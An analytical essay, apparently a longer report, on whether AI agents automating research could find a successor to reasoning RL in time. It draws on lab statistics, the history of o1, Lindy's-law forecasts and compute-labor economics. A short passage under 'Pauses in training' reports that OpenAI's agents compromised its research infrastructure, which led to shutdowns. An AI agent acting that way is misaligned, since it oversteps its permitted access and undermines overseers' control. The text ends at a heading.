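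According to OpenAI's figures, agents do a great deal of work, with a lot of supervision. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organization. Before June, they had worked less time than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this counts work handed to agents and does not mean they could replace three researchers. In February, Ball said OpenAI envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated interns within about nine months. At 3.1 agent-days per person, that many would require a research staff of more than 30,000, and Ball put the whole workforce of a leading laboratory in the thousands.

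Supervision matters most for longer tasks. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The text that OpenAI's agents produced grew in every category of work between January and August, but high-level planning, which is much of what separates a researcher from an intern, remained a minimal share. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since counting began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

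The March 2028 target is only loosely defined. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as able to set its own research questions, which would be a large step beyond the intern. But OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, so even success in March 2028 might not satisfy the stricter definition of automated research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers says some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

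A forecaster who extends recent trends to 2028 has already assumed that gains from RL will not flatten much before then, or that something else will take RL's place. Using that forecast to argue that flattening won't matter is therefore partly circular.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, said on the company's podcast in November that agents control part of the compute for Gemini, Google's main family of models, and use it to run experiments for the next version (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*; Schock, 2026, *Deepmind*). The listing on moon.fm (2026) dates the episode to 19 November.

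GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in some parts of the research process, models already test hypotheses on their own, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results, and that these agents' share of compute is set to grow. Faisal adds that the agents decide which experiments to run within their budgets. Choosing experiments this way is a small part of the judgment that critics expect to be hardest to automate. The significance of these claims depends on how much compute the agents control and which experiments they choose, and DeepMind has disclosed neither. Agents that adjust the settings of small trial runs would matter much less than agents that could test a rival to reasoning RL.

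Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that, in the Financial Times interview published at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu credited advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop the next AI, for the faster release of better Gemini models. But on the podcast, he had said that recursive self-improvement was still some way off. The two statements are compatible if he meant AI assistance in the interview and a fully automated cycle on the podcast. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. The interview is evidence that he thinks AI is speeding up DeepMind's work, but it is little evidence of when AI could do the work alone.

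### Pauses in training

Laboratories can also choose to move both dates. On 20 July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system it used to run training, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

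When OpenAI further restricted work on Astra on 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities, compute moved to other models. Over the following week, in the RL work OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says its researchers found other uses for the freed chips. A pause on the largest model therefore need not stop research on other models or the search for a successor.

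A pause in RL postpones the date when developers reach the end of the runway, but does not shorten the runway itself, which is measured in orders of magnitude of compute. It may also postpone automation, because the models that would do the research improve more slowly. If a pause delays both by the same amount, it does not change whether automation arrives before the gains flatten.

The effect of a pause depends on what the laboratory pauses. In Case B, pausing RL scaling for three months would move flattening from April to July 2028. If existing agents continued their research and automation still arrived on time, the slowdown would shrink from nine months to six, although progress would also be slow during the pause. Restricting the agents would lengthen the slowdown instead. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation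 and tool use for its most capable models, which could include the agents that do its research. If a similar restriction lasted three months and delayed automation by the same amount while RL continued on weaker models, the slowdown in Case B would grow to twelve months.

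## What the move from pretraining to reasoning models shows

Both cases in the timing comparison allowed six months for finding a successor. The search that produced reasoning RL is the only recent one that can be used to check that figure. People who expect another smooth transition also cite it, because progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing, a new method appeared, and progress sped up. But OpenAI had reasoning RL well before the press reported a problem with pretraining, so the dates fit that account only loosely.

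### The method came before the wall

The table measures each event from November 2024, when the first prominent reports of a slowdown in pretraining appeared.

| Date | Event | Distance from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Researchers at Stanford and Google publish STaR | 32 months before |
| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes work on checking each step of a model's reasoning | 18 months before |
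| November 2023 | Rumors spread of a breakthrough at OpenAI | 12 months before |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 2 months before |
| December 2024 | Ilya Sutskever predicts the end of pretraining | 1 month after |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | 2 months after |

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on problems, trained it on only the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and repeated the process. On a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The researchers pointed out that this method approximates RL, and its reward was essentially the one DeepSeek used three years later. As with RL, the model learned nothing from problems it never solved. To address this, the researchers showed the model the correct answer and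 had it write reasoning that led there.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI trained models to pick the best of 500 attempts at a problem. Models trained on judgments of every step chose better than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. DeepSeek later got its results by rewarding final answers, a simpler method than the one this leading 2023 result had supported.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) traces the rumors of a breakthrough to the days before OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), people inside the company already considered the project, then called Q*, a breakthrough in 2023. Two people told Reuters that they had seen demonstrations in early 2024 in which it answered science and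 mathematics questions that no commercially available model could. One source compared the project with STaR.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved roughly a tenth of the problems on that year's AIME, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

Two months later, The Information reported that OpenAI was changing its strategy because its GPT models were improving more slowly. Employees who tested Orion, the company's next large model, found that it improved on its predecessor much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024). Sutskever told Hu and Tong (*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, 2024) that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a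 research conference that pretraining "will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet (quoted in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*).

The slowdown may explain how much OpenAI had invested in reasoning by 2024, since laboratories probably saw it before reporters did, but it does not explain why OpenAI started. Hunter Lightman, a member of the o1 team, said in autumn 2024 that he had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years and had spent most of that time teaching models mathematics. He therefore joined around the spring of 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out.

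### Years of work on an unfashionable idea

Lightman was speaking in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Noam Brown said that much of the research failed, but OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept investing through the setbacks. Ilge Akkaya had joined the company's robotics team, believing that robots were the way forward, but that work ran into obstacles.

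The idea behind o1 was also out of fashion. Deep RL, or RL with neural networks, greatly excited the field from about 2015 to 2019, but Brown recalled that many researchers lost faith in it after GPT-3 succeeded without it. Pretraining's successor was thus partly an old method, which fits Alexander's claim that laboratories already have proposals to try when scaling fails.

Published results gave little reason to go back to RL. According to *T1* (2025), published in the same month as R1, earlier studies had suggested that RL brought fairly modest gains on complex reasoning. One of those studies was by DeepSeek's own researchers and introduced GRPO, the algorithm they later used for R1. An automated researcher that relied on the literature might have passed over RL as late as 2024.

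An automated researcher that followed test scores would have done better, at least near the end. Lightman, who had been less sure of the approach than Brown, became convinced when a model trained this way beat all the systems the team had built specially for mathematics, and he could read its reasoning and see it catch its own mistakes and backtrack. Before then, OpenAI kept the work going largely because its leaders believed in the approach.

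o1-preview came out about 30 months after STaR. If OpenAI had started only when the slowdown made the news, it would have released o1-preview in about May 2027 at the same pace. To find a successor in six months instead of 30, research would have to run five times as fast. If AI agents worked ten times as fast as people, and people did the rest at their usual speed, the agents would have to do about 89% of the work.

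Lightman said newcomers from universities might be surprised at how many of OpenAI's problems are engineering rather than research, which gives some reason to think that engineering could account for a large part of the 30 months. But no amount of labor could have shortened the wait for a better pretrained model. Shen and colleagues point out that reasoning RL needs a capable model to start from, which suggests that some of the 30 months were spent waiting for one.

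Reasoning models took less time to copy than to discover. DeepSeek published R1 four months after o1-preview, and Hu and Tong reported in November 2024 that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had been working on their own versions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the version trained by RL alone produced text that mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company alternated RL with supervised training. In one stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model wrote many attempts, and DeepSeek kept the best, mixed them with other material and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so examples. This is similar to the STaR loop of 2022.

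### A large gain for little training compute

Another successor like reasoning RL would be very valuable. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models brought a tenfold gain, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold. These models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, while ordinary growth in total compute would have taken about 20 months to bring the same gain. On the benchmarks Epoch AI used, the gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer.

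Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer answers, each worth roughly a factor of three. Ord gives longer answers the larger share. In his account, the first reasoning models could usefully work about 30 times longer, so the method took little compute to train but a lot to use.

The gains were also uneven. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and they barely moved for writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores in mathematics, where answers can be checked, rose a great deal. The tenfold figure is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base and left out other algorithmic progress made over the same period. A successor to reasoning RL might be similarly uneven, restarting progress in some fields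 and leaving others where they were. Forecasts for the fields that didn't improve would still depend on the runway.

### What became of pretraining

Whether the 2024 move to reasoning models was a rescue depends on whether pretraining had reached its limit. Sutskever thought the limit was data, which would be lasting. Hu and Tong also described power shortages, hardware failures, and training runs that take months before researchers learn how good the model is. Money and better equipment can reduce these problems.

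GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was weaker evidence that pretraining had hit a wall than it seemed. Transformer reports that many people found the model disappointing, and quotes Josh You's belief that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But its pretraining compute increased only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for an earlier GPT step, so people should have expected a smaller improvement even if scaling still worked. It also had to compete with reasoning models without having had reasoning RL.

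GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to the larger gains laboratories got from putting their limited compute into post-training, the stage that includes reasoning RL. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Weaker evidence from late 2025 points the same way. In a blog post, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) took the launch of Google's Gemini 3 as proof that pretraining still brought gains. He said the model had the same number of parameters as Gemini 2.5, about a trillion, but performed far better. His evidence was a tweet from Google's Oriol Vinyals, and comparing finished models cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from RL.

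Some people in online forecasting discussions argue that a lack of suitable hardware held back reasoning training for the largest models. Very large models need newer chips to run affordably, and RL consists mostly of running the model. On this view, OpenAI could not give a model of GPT-4.5's size proper reasoning training until about late 2025, and the first models to combine much larger pretraining with RL came out around then. They estimate that those models used 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Companies don't publish these numbers, so outsiders must infer them from prices and chip supplies.

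Most of this evidence suggests that developers postponed pretraining because RL was a better use of scarce compute. Sutskever may still be right about the supply of text, since gains from better recipes or synthetic data would not contradict him. But if pretraining could still improve models, the 2024 case is better evidence that companies switch to a method that needs less compute when they have one than that a new paradigm rescues progress when an old one ends. This partly helps the runway argument, because it leaves room for the renewed scaling of pretraining that Bob McGrew expected.

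### What one case can show

The move from pretraining to reasoning models supports the claim that successor methods exist. It gives much less support to the claim that automated labor can find one on demand, because people found this one, started years before they needed it, and got little help from AI systems. Lightman mentioned that o1 had already written a couple of changes to OpenAI's code, but it could only have done so once the method worked.

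It is also the case that everyone remembers. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of another success from a short record:

chance = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule gives 2/3 from the 2024 case alone. A fairer record would include other times when the field's favorite method lost momentum. When enthusiasm for deep RL faded around 2019, language models were ready to replace it, so that counts as a second success. When researchers gave up on early neural networks around 1970, the approach took decades to recover, and the hand-written rules that replaced it also stalled, so those count as two failures. With two successes in four trials, the rule gives 1/2.

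The difference between 2/3 and 1/2 is small, and with so few cases, reclassifying one could easily change the answer. A larger bias arises because a list of the discoveries behind today's chatbots leaves out methods that stalled and never recovered, along with the people who spent careers on them. Every success on the list also came from human researchers, so even a long record would be weak evidence of how well AI systems would make such discoveries.

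### Estimating the wait with Lindy's law

Alexander's estimate on Astral Codex Ten does not depend on what happened in 2024. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If t years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance of another within s years is:

chance = s / (t + s)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer. The chance of an equally large advance within nine more years is 9/18, or 50%, and within three years it is 3/12, or 25%.

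The formula assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. In that case, the nine years already elapsed are at least three quarters of the gap, and the remaining wait is at most three years. There is also a 25% chance that the present falls in the first quarter, in which case the remaining wait is at least 27 years. Alexander mentions the heavy tail but gives figures only for the middle and short end of the range.

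The answer changes a great deal with the size of the advance. The table applies the formula to the landmarks on his list.

| Last advance of that size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
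| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 5% |

Alexander used the third and fourth rows because he was answering skeptics who think human-level AI needs an advance as novel as the transformer. The runway argument requires only another step like reasoning RL, which is the first row. Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning may have produced a larger gain than the transformer also supports using the first row, because ranking advances by measured gain would put the most recent transformer-sized one in 2024.

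The 60% rests on a single gap of two years, however. The rest of the list contains more information. If advances arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and n of them have come in the T years since the first (counting the first), the chance of another within s years is:

chance = 1 − (T / (T + s))ⁿ

With n = 1, this is Lindy's law. Alexander's list has four advances since 2010, which gives a 50% chance of another within three years. Starting in 1967 adds one advance and a gap of 43 years, which lowers the chance to 22%. For advances at least as large as the transformer, the chance is 29% counting from 2010 and 14% counting from 1967. Starting the list when deep learning began to succeed therefore roughly doubles the forecast, and nobody can show that the earlier years are irrelevant.

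The formula also assumes that each discovery is a surprise on the day it appears. The list dates reasoning RL to 2024, but STaR was two years old by then, and a researcher at OpenAI in late 2023 would have had good reason to expect reasoning RL soon. Someone who knows what the laboratories are testing today should put more weight on that knowledge than on any formula.

Alexander thinks the rate of discovery will rise because the field keeps attracting researchers and AI systems will eventually add to them. He expects this to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If automation made research four times as fast and discoveries rose in proportion, each year would bring as many discoveries as four do now. The chance of another advance the size of reasoning RL in the first year after automation would then rise from 33% to 67%, and the chance of one the size of the transformer from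 10% to 31%. Both of the higher figures depend on his most optimistic assumption, and even at 67%, there would be a one in three chance of no such advance that year.

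## Whether research is limited by labor or by computing power

Automation that makes research four times as fast will produce four times as many discoveries only if researchers can also test four times as many ideas. Tests of AI methods run on chips, and automation gives a laboratory many more researchers but no more chips.

Suppose a laboratory reserves 100,000 chips for experiments, and a convincing test of a new training method takes 1,000 of them for a month. The laboratory can run 100 tests a month, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. If 5% of the ideas it tests work, it finds five improvements a month. A million automated researchers could choose ideas more carefully, but even if every test succeeded, they would find 100 a month, 20 times as many. To find more, they would have to learn as much from tests that use fewer chips.

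OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, according to an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

### How easily labor replaces compute

Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs yields. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

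Y = [½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, each measured relative to its starting level. If labor rises 100-fold while compute stays at 1, then at σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so Y = 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), so Y = 10. At σ = 2, the exponent is ½, so Y = (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

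| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can raise research output only up to a limit. With equal weights on labor and compute, that limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times current output. Finding a successor to reasoning RL in six months, instead of the 30 months that reasoning RL took, would require research to run five times as fast. No amount of labor alone can achieve that if σ is below about 0.7.

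That figure is close to an estimate for American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in manufacturing is 0.7, and that a similar value in AI research would soon stop any acceleration from software alone.

Equal weights may also overstate labor's role. In this formula, the weights match each input's share of spending at the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute's weight is two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6.

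### Opposite answers from the same companies

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer one from AI companies' spending. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace one with the other, but will keep the ratio the same if it needs the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity is roughly the percentage change in that ratio for each 1% change in the relative price.

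The dataset has 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages came from company accounts, job advertisements and similar sources.

The baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58. At that value, if compute became half as expensive relative to staff, companies would buy about six times as much of it per employee. Labor and compute would be good substitutes, so a large supply of automated researchers could advance research without more chips.

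Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they calculated by dividing its experiment compute by the compute of its training runs. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

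Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The elasticity would be the same if the true share were higher, but not if the share changed over time. In the second model, a constant share means the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong.

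The baseline has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Ideas that work only at large scale

The two models may each be right about a different kind of research. A researcher can find out on a few chips whether a faster way to multiply matrices works. For this kind of research, the relevant input is raw compute, and careful thought can replace much of it. The main question about a new paradigm is whether it keeps improving as developers scale it up, and small tests are poor evidence of that.

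In the earlier example, a new method overtook an established one only at about 700 times the compute of a typical experiment. If a typical experiment uses 0.1% of a laboratory's experiment compute, a test at that scale uses 70%, so the laboratory could run only one at a time.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements behave this way. They report a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found algorithmic progress in pretraining of about 2.5x a year at the largest scales but only 1.5x a year at small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with a formula:

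C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both 100, and capability is 10,000. If automated researchers raise algorithm quality to 1,000 but compute stays at 100, capability is still 10,000. If compute then doubles, capability rises to 40,000, because there is enough compute to use more of what the researchers discovered.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation of the pattern. While developers expected compute to keep growing, they had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, and automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for them. That is plausible, but such methods would be a different kind of progress from the kind in the historical record, so the record is little help in predicting how fast it would go.

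The compute a successor needs also depends on what it replaces. Reasoning RL took little compute to try because it started from existing pretrained models. Another method that adds a stage to existing models might take just as little to test. A replacement for the transformer or for pretraining would require training a new model from scratch at every size tested. The original transformer experiments were small, but the transformer only had to beat the language systems of 2017. Researchers today would have to show that a replacement beats models that have been scaled and refined for years, or at least give convincing evidence that it would.

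### Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

The 2026 economics papers ask a more ambitious question, which is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each trip around this loop returns more than it started with. They write the condition as the product of three terms:

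return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. It falls as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

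The last term measures how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. Its estimated value is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a tenfold gain adds about 15. This estimate comes from the effect of training compute on index scores, assuming that an efficiency gain helps as much as the same gain in compute.

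Nobody has measured the middle term, which is the percentage increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. But the other two terms determine how large it would have to be for the loop to return a full 1%. If 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points, each point has to add about 15% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic staff have estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. They conclude that the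 loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress, and their sources give different estimates of that speed. The table changes only that estimate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
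|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x | Pretraining at the largest scales | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | Pretraining (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9% from recent experience would already be enough. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR, so their conclusion is a reasonable guess that better data could reverse.

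Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the loop differently. In his model, AI systems can do a share of the many tasks that make up AI research. AI progress can increase that share, which he calls capability, or reduce the compute the systems need for tasks they already do, which he calls efficiency. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people become the limit because they still have to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a laboratory has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more tasks.

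He estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total amount of past research doubles. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both numbers to exceed 1. He measures capability as the most research that people could support if AI labor were unlimited, and estimates 3.45 for it (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). His estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an acceleration. He warns that this is not a probability, since the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

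The 49% figure does not account for time spent waiting for chips, because compute in Tadepalli's model only runs automated researchers. He notes that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model". He also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so the model does not cover full automation. The model is useful mainly for showing that even the labor side of the loop is uncertain. Adding a shortage of experiment compute could only make acceleration less likely.

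### Getting more research from the same chips

Forethought, which has given the fullest reply to the compute objection, argues in part that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide. They mostly come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise that ratio by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times, which is more than unlimited labor could achieve at an elasticity of 0.7, though it is a guess by a very small group.

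People discussing Forethought's argument online have added that the formula gives absurd answers from some starting points. For a world with today's chips and a single slow researcher, an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights imply that adding researchers could at most double the speed of research, although today's laboratories plainly work more than twice as fast as one slow researcher would. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings in the table above as forecasts. There may still be a ceiling, but the formula can't be used to locate it from a starting point so far away.

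A more direct reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that developers also use these efficiency gains to train better models, and experiments have to scale up with those models. Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

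That is strong evidence against an elasticity of substitution of zero between labor and computing power in AI research as a whole. It is weaker evidence about successors to reinforcement learning, because most measured algorithmic progress consists of efficiency gains.

Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A laboratory that can do this for every idea can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But OpenAI was predicting the behaviour of a method it had already scaled several times, and a new paradigm would have no such record until researchers had scaled it a few times. Forethought also notes that if the best systems were as large as a hypothetical GPT-12, experiments the size of GPT-3 might teach researchers little.

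Abundant labor could also make each experiment more useful. Automated researchers could check code for bugs before a run starts, watch the run constantly, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare the result with every earlier one. In the laboratory with 100 tests a month, this would free chips sooner and raise the share of ideas that work.

Forethought also suggests that researchers could move to work that uses little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. They might find a way to do without training, with AI systems designing their successors explicitly, as programmers once wrote rules by hand. Methods that used more compute outperformed hand-written rules, but Forethought argues that this happened while compute was growing much faster than the number of researchers. With millions of automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips, explicit design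 might have the advantage. Doing without training is the most speculative of the replies, and it would produce a successor that developers couldn't scale up in the familiar way.

Forethought also calculates how much delay full training runs would cause if efficiency gains kept shortening them. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total time for any number of runs is at most 2 / (1 − 0.75), or eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. These totals matter for an explosion, which needs many generations of models, but less for a single successor, which might need only one or two full runs.

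When Forethought accounts for fixed hardware, it lowers its estimate of the return to software research to between about 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both slowing and accelerating progress. One reason is that growing compute may have made easy improvements available at each new scale, and these would stop if the hardware stayed the same. In a later note, Forethought estimates that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude in under a year despite the shortage of compute.

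### Finding one successor

Most of this dispute is about an explosion, in which each round of AI improvement leads to a larger one without new hardware. The runway argument requires only one timely successor to reasoning RL, while companies keep buying chips. The loop can therefore be too weak for an explosion and still speed up research enough to find that successor in time.

Even a feedback loop that fades adds to progress. If each point on the index raises research effort by 9%, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. The gains total about 2.3%, more than double the original 1%.

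Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automating AI research would speed up progress even without an explosion. A rough calculation in an online discussion of the idea assumes that labor and compute contribute equally to software progress, that compute keeps growing at its present rate, and that automation doubles the growth rate of research labor. The doubling alone makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. If the feedback from better software to more labor then triples the effect, software progress runs 4.5 times as fast. AI progress as a whole runs a little under three times as fast, because half of it comes from compute, which keeps its present pace. If the feedback only doubles the effect, software progress runs three times as fast and AI progress as a whole twice as fast.

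Efficiency gains alone would have to come about four times as fast to make up for the loss of RL's early growth, so this calculation gives speedups both above and below what developers would need. It also assumes an elasticity of 1, and a lower one would reduce the speedup. One participant in the discussion doubted that there would be any speedup. He argued that today's models learn deep new skills only when developers train the next version, so research that requires learning many such skills in sequence would still move only as fast as new models arrive, even if AI systems did all of it.

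In the search for a successor to reinforcement learning, the size of a convincing test matters more than the average speed of research. Suppose each test takes two months, and people would have to test 50 candidates to find one that works. Automated researchers who were better at choosing candidates might need to test only 10.

| Share of experiment compute per test | Tests at the same time | Time for 50 candidates | Time for 10 candidates |
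|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 10 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 2 | 50 months | 10 months |

If tests are small, labor is the only limit, and a laboratory with enough automated researchers could finish the search well within the six months allowed earlier. If tests are large, adding researchers with the same taste would not shorten the search at all. Better taste would save a great deal of time but still may not be enough.

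New chips would also help. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's experiment compute grew that fast and the tests stayed the same size, the 50 months in the last row would shrink to about 18, and the 10 months to about seven. But the tests might grow, because a successor has to beat the best existing models, which would also be improving.

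A laboratory could also take chips away from reasoning RL once larger runs stopped producing worthwhile gains. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, giving up final training runs entirely would add only about 11% to experiment compute. Redirecting existing experiments would free far more, since many presumably serve the current paradigm. But the laboratory would then be testing ideas that will mostly fail instead of improving the models it sells.

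## What AI agents have discovered in machine learning so far

If a laboratory gave its spare chips to AI agents, what it learned would depend on which experiments the agents ran and how well they interpreted the results. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving agents chips, a goal and, in the longest trials, more than a week to work. Agents have set records on narrow goals, such as speeding up a known training procedure, but have mostly failed on broad ones, such as answering a research question from scratch.

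### Speed records for training small models

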